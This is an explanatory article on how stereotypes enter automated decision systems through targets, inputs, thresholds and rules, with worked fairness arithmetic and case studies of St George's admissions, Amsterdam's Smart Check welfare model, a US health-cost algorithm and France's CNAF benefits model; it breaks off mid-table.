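# Detecting stereotypes built into automated decision systems beyond their training data

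## Where assumptions sit in an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives an official a score, flag or ranking to act on. Public bodies use them to choose which welfare claims to check, lenders to grant or refuse credit, health services to allocate care, and employers to sort job applicants. Many contain a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. Those records may leave out part of the population or preserve old prejudice, and critics tend to look there first when a system turns out to treat one group worse than another. People also choose what the system predicts, which facts about a person it takes in, how it weighs them and at what point it acts. Any of those choices can carry an assumption about a group, even if the records are accurate and representative.

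### The parts of a system

A hypothetical city pays income support and receives 2,000 applications a year. Most are in order, but some contain mistakes, and the city has too few investigators to examine them all. It commissions a system to pick out the applications worth checking.

The city must first choose a target, the outcome that the model will predict. Possible targets include "the applicant lied", "the city overpaid" and "an investigator found an error", and the model would flag different people depending on which one the city chose. Suppose it chooses "an investigator found an error". Its engineers then gather training data, the files of earlier applications, each with a label that records the target's value for that case. They also choose the inputs, the facts about an applicant that the model will receive, such as income, rent, household size, missed appointments and country of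 birth. Some inputs act as proxies for other facts. A postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live apart.

Next the engineers fit the model. A program searches for the input weights that best reproduce the labels, and the engineers decide what "best" means, for instance whether a missed error should count for more than a false alarm. Overall accuracy is not a sufficient measure. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an imaginary hiring model in which two different boundaries between "accept" and "reject" are equally accurate on the same applicants, yet one can be harder on a particular group.

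The fitted model scores each new application, and the city sets the threshold above which the system acts. Programmers may add coded rules that apply regardless of the score, such as "send every application from an address with four or more adults to an investigator". Finally, an official receives the flag and may trust it or set it aside.

Amsterdam built a system of this kind, which it lists in the Dutch algorithm register as Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed it, the city trained the model on past investigations to predict which welfare applications were "investigation worthy". The model took 15 inputs and sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. None of the inputs was an applicant's sex or ethnicity, though the designers knew that some might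 be proxies for these. The city also admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation.

### How a score works

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models that can produce such a score, and its arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

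probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The sum is the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Adding a number to the sum therefore multiplies the odds. Suppose the city's model has an input that equals 1 for applicants born abroad and 0 for everyone else, with a coefficient of 0.89. Since e^0.89 is about 2.4, being born abroad multiplies the odds of a predicted error by about 2.4 when the other inputs are held fixed, and this factor is called the odds ratio.

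If an applicant's other answers give a risk of 10%, being born abroad raises the odds from 0.111 to 0.271, and the probability becomes 0.271 / 1.271, or about 21%. An odds ratio of 2.4 multiplies a low risk by nearly 2.4, but a higher risk by less. It raises a 1% risk to about 2.4% and a 50% risk to about 71%.

How much this matters to the applicant depends on the threshold. If the city investigates everyone above 20%, it investigates the applicant born abroad but not the locally born one, though all their other answers match. In effect, the city applies a lower threshold to applicants born abroad, because it investigates them once their remaining inputs put the risk at about 9.3%, while a locally born applicant has to reach 20%.

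### Counting the errors

Suppose the city tests the system once by having its investigators check all 2,000 applications by hand, including those the system did not flag. Each application then falls into one of four boxes in a table called a confusion matrix. The counts here are invented.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, error present (true positive, TP) | 60 | 160 |
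| Flagged, no error (false positive, FP) | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged, error present (false negative, FN) | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no error (true negative, TN) | 810 | 640 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selection rate: (TP + FP) / all | 15% | 32% |
| False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 20% |
| False discovery rate: FP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive share: FP / all | 9% | 16% |

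The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true. It is 10% for people born locally and 20% for people born abroad. The difference may arise because the city prints the form in only one language, rather than because of dishonesty.

The measures have different denominators. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct forms whom the system flags anyway, and it is twice as high for applicants born abroad as for those born locally. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged by mistake, and it is higher for those born locally. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged, so it describes how the burden of needless investigation falls on each group.

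A defender of the system could correctly quote its false discovery rate, and a critic could correctly quote its false positive rate. The two measures also conflicted for Amsterdam's first model. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants (39.6%, against 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants), but the false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants (43.9%, against 25.9% for Dutch applicants).

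Better engineering cannot remove all of this conflict. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. In the table, 10% × 0.9 gives 9%, and 20% × 0.8 gives 16%. If two groups have different base rates, equal false positive rates therefore produce unequal false positive shares, unless the system wrongly flags nobody. Someone has to choose which measure to equalise, and that choice builds another judgement about groups into the system.

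### What counts as an encoded stereotype

An encoded stereotype is a generalisation about a group that a system applies to individuals through its target, inputs, settings, rules or code. The coefficient of 0.89 is an example because it raises the score of every applicant born abroad based on a pattern in that group, whatever the individual wrote on the form. The generalisation may be true on average, as it is in the table, but the system also raises the scores of the four in five applicants born abroad who filled in the form correctly.

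Defects other than encoded stereotypes can produce similar disparities, but they need different repairs. If the training files include only 30 people born abroad, and nine of them happened to make errors, a higher rate than in the group as a whole, the model will overestimate the group's risk. This is sampling error, which more files will reduce. If an investigator recorded an error in a correct application, the label is wrong and someone can correct it. If the program swaps the day and month on foreign birth certificates and so reports a mismatch, that is a software fault, which programmers can fix. An encoded stereotype can remain after all these repairs, in a system with ample data, accurate labels and code that runs as intended. In practice, these problems can overlap. Investigators who distrust migrants may record errors that are not there, and a model fitted to their labels will reproduce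 that distrust in its coefficients.

Unequal results are not enough to show that a system contains a stereotype. Catherine Stinson's philosophical analysis *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. Because the boards were slow to hire teachers, the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The rule hurt these pupils even though it wasn't based on any assumption about what Chinese-Canadian children are like.

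A system can be biased without anyone intending to discriminate. Stinson distinguishes where bias sits in a system from who is responsible for it, and points out that the programmers' good intentions are weak evidence about whether the model is biased. This distinction helps in assessing Amnesty International's claim about the Dutch tax authorities, whose childcare benefits model took "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an input. Amnesty found that people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores, and concluded from the input that the system's designers or users assumed some nationalities were more prone to fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The higher scores show that the system generalised from nationality. It is harder to infer the designers' beliefs from an input, because a fitting program can give nationality a weight without anyone having thought about it. Whether the law forbids the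 generalisation depends on the characteristic and on the justification the authority can offer.

### An early case: St George's

Computer screening of this kind is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first sift of applications. He wanted to save time and hoped to make the process more consistent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates and designed the program to imitate them. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, British Medical Journal, 1988) reports that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

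The national application form did not ask about race, so the program's users deduced it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities then had a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Accounts of the scoring differ on whether the program penalised applicants by subtracting points or adding them. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off a score and that women lost three points on average. Joe Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, remembers points being added. Collier was one of two lecturers who reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's race-relations watchdog. In November 1986 he asked the operator to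 enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, which meant an interview. When he asked for the same applicant to be entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. On this evidence, the program added penalty points and a high score was bad. The 18-point gap matches 15 plus 3, though the figure for women was an average, so the match may be partly luck.

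Collier had run what auditors now call a paired test, which compares a system's outputs for two cases that differ only in a chosen characteristic. Because he changed sex and ethnicity together, his test alone could not show how much each contributed to the penalty. The commission's inquiry found the school guilty of discrimination, and the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988). Comparing student numbers with those at Westminster Medical School would not have raised suspicion, because about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster.

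Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". This fairly describes where the prejudice came from but leaves out what the program's author contributed. Franglen chose to have the program imitate the panel's past gradings. The form had no entry for race, so the program could penalise race only after someone had built in a way to infer it. As far as anyone has reported, the gradings accurately recorded what the panel had done, so a reviewer looking for faulty data would have found nothing to correct.

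### Is bias a data problem?

Many AI researchers have held a view similar to Lowry and Macpherson's, that a model passes on the bias in its data and adds none of its own. Stinson quotes a well-known statement of this view from June 2020. After an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added that if the same system were trained on faces from Senegal, everyone would look African. The view is plausible in a case like this, because if the only fault is that a dataset leaves people out, then adding them is the right repair, as Stinson accepts.

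*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes three kinds of bias by origin. Preexisting bias exists in society or in the designers before the system is built. Technical bias comes from the machinery, as when a small screen hides some of the options, and from turning a vague concept into something a computer can process. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind. For example, a system may give written instructions to people who cannot read. Training data is an obvious route for preexisting bias, but a designer's own beliefs can also enter through a hand-written rule.

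The three kinds of bias overlap. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a phone app that reported potholes so a city could direct repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. One could attribute this bias to existing inequality, the choice of technology, or a mismatch between expected and actual users. Stinson finds it more useful to ask at which stage of the work the bias occurs, and an auditor deciding what to change will probably agree.

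In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2021) challenges the view that bias is only a data problem. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, engineers can repair the data only if they know in advance which sensitive attributes will matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. Those conditions rarely hold, and even when they do, a model may still pick up proxies for those attributes. Hooker also argues that design choices, such as how long to train a model or whether to apply differential privacy (a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person), affect its accuracy for groups with few examples in the data. Changing such a setting may be much cheaper than collecting comprehensive data.

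LeCun's defenders can reply that the setting would matter less if the affected groups had more examples. Hooker's examples therefore show data and design acting together, but they don't settle whether design can do harm when nobody is missing from the data. The grading of British school-leavers in 2020 is better evidence. After the pandemic cancelled final exams, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers proposed. Stinson notes that the data included every school's past results. But the model tied each pupil's grade to those results. A pupil whose school had never produced an A* could not receive one, however good the pupil's own work. Grades rose on average at fee-paying schools and fell at state schools in poor areas.

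This was an encoded stereotype, because the model applied a generalisation about a school's pupils to each of them. The past results surely reflected an unequal society, but they were also what the schools had achieved, so correcting the data for that inequality would have meant falsifying it.

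## Why bias can remain after the training data is corrected

An agency that finds its system flagging one group too often usually tries to repair the training data first. It can delete the protected characteristic, a trait such as sex or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. It can also collect files that represent the population better, correct wrong labels, or give some files more influence than others when it fits the model. Each repair changes one part of the system and leaves the rest unchanged. Amsterdam tried deleting protected characteristics and reweighting files for Smart Check, but in a live trial the disparities reappeared in the opposite direction.

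### Removing the protected characteristic

Removing sex or nationality from a model's inputs prevents the model from weighting it directly. But the labels and other inputs stay the same, and the model may recover much of the missing information from those inputs. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested the effect of removing the sensitive attribute. They fitted decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions, to four datasets, with and without the attribute. For each tree, they calculated the gap between two groups' chances of receiving the favourable prediction.

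| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (percentage points) | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| US communities and crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

In the US census data, the tree predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and deleting the sex attribute did not narrow the gap. One likely reason is that the data also recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife. In the Dutch data, where the tree predicted who had a prestigious occupation, the same deletion cut the gap by almost half. Deletion can therefore help, but an agency has to test the model afterwards to find out how much.

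The agency can also delete the inputs that correlate most closely with the characteristic. This usually narrows the gap further, with some loss of accuracy. It is hard to know where to stop, because every possible input correlates with protected characteristics to some degree, as Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, a Dutch law article.

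The agency should also keep a record of the characteristic outside the model, because without it nobody can compare the groups' error rates or reweight the data.

### Representative samples and accurate labels

Better sampling changes whose files the model learns from. It is the right fix when a group is missing, or when investigators checked some people far more readily than others. The training data for Rotterdam's former welfare model did not represent young people properly, a problem that Meuwese and colleagues say has a fairly clear solution. They add that a model can become biased whatever the quality of its data, through inputs that look innocent. Rotterdam's inputs included postcode and low literacy, both of which correlate with a migration background. A perfectly representative sample would only have measured those correlations more precisely. The same limit applies when an agency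 checks claims at random to build its sample, as the French benefits agency did for one of its models.

Correcting the labels of individual cases does not remove a real difference between groups, such as the one in the hypothetical city. A model fitted to the corrected files will still give applicants born abroad higher scores if its inputs distinguish the groups. Rechecking also achieves less where the label has no settled meaning, since two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an Amsterdam application was "investigation worthy".

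Some engineers alter labels for another purpose, to make the groups' outcomes equal. Kamiran and Calders call their version "massaging" and illustrate it with ten job applicants, of whom four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in success rates multiplied by the sizes of both groups and divided by the total, here 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The engineers use a preliminary model to find the unsuccessful woman with the best prospects and the successful man with the weakest, then reverse both labels without evidence that either original decision was wrong. Three people in each group are then labelled successful.

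### Reweighting

Reweighting reaches the same balance without touching a label. It gives some training cases more influence than others, using the formula

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

where a is the group and y the label. The top of the fraction is the share of cases that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually does. Applied to the same ten applicants, it gives these weights:

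| | Cases | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, successful | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, unsuccessful | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, successful | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, unsuccessful | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The fitting program now gives a mistake about the unsuccessful man twice as much weight as before. In the weighted data, three-fifths of each group succeed, so sex and success are no longer linked.

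The formula removes the link between group and label whether or not prejudice caused it. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge this with the example of a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, and so is tempted to use ethnicity as a proxy. Doing so would make its predictions more accurate but would still be unlawful. An agency that reweights in such a case knowingly gives up some accuracy. The loss can be small. In the US census data, a related method that duplicates and drops borderline cases cut the decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

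Three limits matter for what happened in Amsterdam. Equal weighted totals do not guarantee equal predictions, because the model scores people on other inputs that still differ between groups. The formula balances only the groups that someone has put into it. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on cases held back from the same datasets. This is a fair test of the methods, but it cannot show how a corrected model will behave when later applicants differ from earlier ones.

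### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the Smart Check model in 2019 to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. The model's 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the designers left out nationality, age and sex, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

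The city chose an explainable boosting machine. Like logistic regression, it adds up a separate contribution from each input, but the fitting program also determines the shape of each contribution. For instance, risk could rise with the number of addresses and then level off. An official can see how much each input added to an applicant's score, but, as Meuwese and colleagues note, the statistics behind each contribution remain opaque.

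The training data consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers under the old process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model therefore learned from people someone had already thought worth investigating.

The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had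 erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. This is some evidence against the view that a model simply passes on the habits of the process it replaces, though the labels came from the results of investigations, not the caseworkers' first suspicions.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled investigation worthy, it gave people with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. It did the reverse among the rest. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups' false positive shares on the earlier applications. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained.

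Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had already asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

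The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the old process had, and was no better at identifying the applications that deserved to be flagged. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and after an evaluation the city decided in early 2024 not to adopt the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, which must be a mistake, because Meuwese and colleagues had reported the decision in March 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000,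 plus €35,000 for a consultancy contract.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a choice, since it returned applicants to caseworkers whose own errors were uneven. His objection is fair and affects how to interpret the failure, because the pilot completely replaced the old process and the city had no caseworker results from those months to compare with the model's.

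### How the error rates are tied together

An identity that links the base rate to three measures of error makes Amsterdam's figures for its first model easier to interpret. Let p be a group's base rate and TPR its true positive rate, the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system flags. FPR and FDR are the false positive and false discovery rates.

As a share of the whole group, people flagged correctly make up p × TPR, and people flagged wrongly make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among those flagged, the ratio of wrong to right is FDR / (1 − FDR). Therefore

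(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × FDR / (1 − FDR)

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

The first four rows below come from Lighthouse Reports, and the last two follow from them. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group whose applications were sound, and the remaining share is the base rate.

| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
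|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Implied true positive rate | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The identity gives about 44% for non-Dutch applicants (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.592) and about 26% for Dutch applicants (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.444).

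The false positive rate was thus 1.70 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. The identity splits that ratio into a factor of 1.67 from the difference in base rates, 1.33 from the higher true positive rate, and 0.76 from the lower false discovery rate. If the city had equalised the true positive and false discovery rates, non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would still have faced a false positive rate 1.67 times as high.

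The implied base rates describe the cases tested, as judged by the people who labelled them. They are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged and close to the share of positive labels in the training data, so they don't show that 60% of non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam had something wrong with their applications. If the labellers were more inclined to label a non-Dutch application as worth investigating, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is itself an error, and the identity cannot be used to detect it.

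### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova (2017) used a rearranged form of this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to settle part of a dispute about COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ that much, a rating that is equally reliable for both groups tends to wrongly label a larger share of non-reoffenders as high risk in the group with the higher base rate.

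Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates, a system with the same false discovery rate in both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate in both. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. Any two of the three rates can still be the same in both groups. An agency could in principle match the false discovery and false positive rates across groups if it accepted that the system would miss a larger share of the true cases in one group.

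Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores before anyone applies a threshold. It concerns three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that among people given a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. People without the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people with it. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those exceptions nearly does. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so returning to caseworkers would not avoid this limit.

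The two theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a system that starts far from equality still has plenty of room to improve on all of them. The theorems therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that, where base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap in false discovery rates, in selection rates or in both.

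The hypothetical city provides a counterexample. Suppose its engineers find a more informative input. Among locally born applicants, the new model catches 80 of the 100 errors, up from 60, and false alarms fall from 90 to 80. Among those born abroad, it still catches 160 of the 200 errors, but false alarms fall from 160 to 120. The base rates stay the same.

| | Old model: local / abroad | Gap (points) | New model: local / abroad | Gap (points) |
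|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 15% / 32% | 17 | 16% / 28% | 12 |
| False positive rate | 10% / 20% | 10 | 8.9% / 15% | 6.1 |
| False discovery rate | 60% / 50% | 10 | 50% / 42.9% | 7.1 |
| True positive rate | 60% / 80% | 20 | 80% / 80% | 0 |

Every gap has narrowed, although they cannot all close. An agency that accepted the stronger claim without question might not look for the better input.

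Amsterdam did face a trade-off in practice, since reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened this disparity, which the city had not checked for. These findings cover only one model and one set of weights. The theorems compare several measures across the same groups, so they have no bearing on whether helping migrants must hurt parents.

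### Why the disparities may have reversed

Overcorrection could explain why Dutch applicants fared worse in the pilot. Weights that exactly cancel the link between nationality and label in one set of files will go too far among applicants for whom the link is weaker. But overcorrection is a poor explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by sex. The same reweighted model was biased against men on the earlier applications and against women in the pilot, so something other than the weights must have changed.

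The measured errors may have changed between the first test and the pilot because the applicants were different. The pilot began more than a year after the last of the test applications, and the people applying for welfare in Amsterdam may have changed in ways that affected the 15 inputs. The reviewers' judgement may also have changed. A "wrong" flag in these figures means that a member of staff looked at the application and decided it did not need investigating, a decision that had consequences in the pilot but not in the first test. If staff became stricter or more lenient towards some applicants, the measured errors would have shifted without any change in the model.

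Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean that about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% would mean about 293 women and 240 men, a difference that chance would produce only about once in 200 times. The city also compared several characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a sizeable gap by chance.

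Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, and the training data make this plausible. If a model is fitted to files in which half the cases are positive and then used on a population where only 7% are, a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, corresponds to a real risk of about 9%, provided sound and faulty applications otherwise look the same in both. (Multiplying the odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 by 7 / 93 gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%.) This estimate is rough because the true share of faulty applications is unknown, but a threshold that low would explain the surplus of investigations. It explains the reversal less well. Everyone faced the same threshold, so a low one would affect women more only if more of their scores lay just above it. A higher threshold would probably have reduced the number of needless investigations, but the remaining ones might still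 have fallen unevenly across groups.

The most likely explanation seems to be a change in the applicants or reviewers, together with some luck, but outsiders cannot test this properly. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. The investigators acknowledge that they had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of tampering and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not reproduce all of its own work. It failed to recreate its original split of the files into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall pattern was the same, but these discrepancies make the apparent success of the reweighting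 the least certain result. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, so de Zwart's question about migrant women remained unanswered.

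## What the system is asked to predict

Amsterdam's repairs changed the training files and their weights, but the model still predicted which applications were "investigation worthy". A target like this usually stands in for something nobody has recorded. A hospital that wants to know who needs care has records of what each patient's care cost, and an employer that wants to know who would do a job well has a list of the people it hired. Engineers choose the closest substitute in the database, and the fitting program trains the model to predict it without any information about how it differs from the real goal.

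The difference does little harm to a ranking if it is the same for everyone. But suppose that patients in group A cost a health insurer $1,000 a year for each chronic illness, while patients in group B cost $800 because they find it harder to see a doctor. The insurer offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000. A patient in group A qualifies with four illnesses, but a patient in group B needs five. If the model predicts every bill exactly, an auditor who compares predictions with bills will find no error in either group.

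### Medical need and medical cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Science, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported this pattern in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted what each patient's care would cost and did not use race as an input. Isley, Gaebler and Goel cite this use of cost as an example of a biased label in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), because white patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients.

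To test the program, Obermeyer and colleagues needed a measure of health that did not depend on its score. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They took each patient's score and counted the patient's active chronic illnesses from medical records.
2. They grouped patients with the same score, so that they were comparing people whom the program treated alike.
3. Within each group they compared the health of Black and white patients. At the score where the program automatically put patients forward for extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses.
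4. They repeated the comparison with cost in place of health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

The last step showed that the program did its assigned task about equally well for both groups, so the problem was the task itself. The counts in the first step come from diagnoses, which patients get only by seeing a doctor. If Black patients had poorer access to care, the true gap in health was probably wider than the measured one.

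The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is an estimate of the disparity's size, and a hospital should not expect the same result from changing the target and refitting the model. When the researchers fitted their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses.

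They also shared their findings with the program's manufacturer and worked with it to test a target that combined health with cost. This target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. Hospitals could use it because they already had the diagnoses. Where better labels are expensive or impossible to collect, later researchers have tried to correct the biased ones, for instance by reweighting them. Isley and colleagues object that these methods depend on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels.

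### A French model for overpaid benefits

France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, dealt with the data problem before it fitted its latest model, so the effect of the target is easier to see. The fund's local offices pay 13.8 million households a month and have used the new model since January 2026 to help choose which households to check. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the design. The previous model prompted 166,000 checks in 2024. These were fewer than 1% of all checks but included 46% of inspectors' on-site checks. Only 7% of the model's checks ended in a finding of fraud. The agency says the purpose is to find errors, whether intentional or not.

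CNAF fitted the new model to about 12,000 files from 2022 and 2023, drawn from the random sample of 6,000 households that its staff check each year. Unlike Amsterdam's model, it was therefore not shaped by officials' earlier choices about whom to investigate. This removes the larger and better-known source of bias, though inspectors might still judge some households more harshly once they open a file. The model is a logistic regression, and CNAF has frozen it for several years, so the results of the checks it prompts will not change its coefficients during that time.

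The system predicts overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months. About 18% of the sampled files had such an overpayment. CNAF chose the six-month minimum to avoid checking files for overpayments that would have resolved on their own.

The target excludes underpayments. Members of the agency's ethics committee questioned this choice because mistakes can go either way. According to CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the agency answered that households or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. This is a good reason to focus on overpayments if the aim is to find mistakes that would otherwise persist. However, the 90% figure is an average and does not show which households' underpayments go uncorrected. A check prompted by the model can still uncover an underpayment, and a quarter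 of the money that CNAF's checks of all kinds corrected in 2024 was owed to households. But the model will not move a household up the list if its only likely error is an underpayment.

The fixed sum of €600 comes to €100 a month over six months, which is a larger share of a small benefit than of a large one.

| Monthly benefit | Share of the payment that must be wrong to reach €600 in six months |
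|---|---|
| €90 | Cannot reach it |
| €150 | 67% |
| €200 | 50% |
| €600 | 17% |
| €1,500 | 6.7% |

If half of a €150 monthly payment is wrong, the household receives €450 too much over six months, and its file does not meet the target. A 7% error in a €1,500 monthly payment does meet it, because the excess is €630, even though the first household's error was about seven times as large in proportion to its benefit. Errors that last longer can be smaller and still meet the target, but the household with the smaller benefit still needs a proportionally larger error. Over two years, the excess reaches €600 with an error of about 17% for the household on €150 and about 1.7% for the household on €1,500.

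The effect appears in the published odds ratios. CNAF built two versions of the model because it has begun to fill in households' quarterly income declarations with data from employers and other agencies. The first version, with 17 inputs, covers the months before this change, and the second, with 11, covers the months after. A household's score weights each version by its share of the past 24 months, so the second will fully replace the first in March 2027.

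| Household characteristic | Odds ratio before pre-filling | Odds ratio after pre-filling | Share of such files meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefits under €200 a month | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| €200 to €1,400 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Over €1,400 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| No in-work benefit | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| In-work benefit under €150 a month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 22% |
| €150 to €250 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 29% |
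| Over €250 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Partner not working | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |

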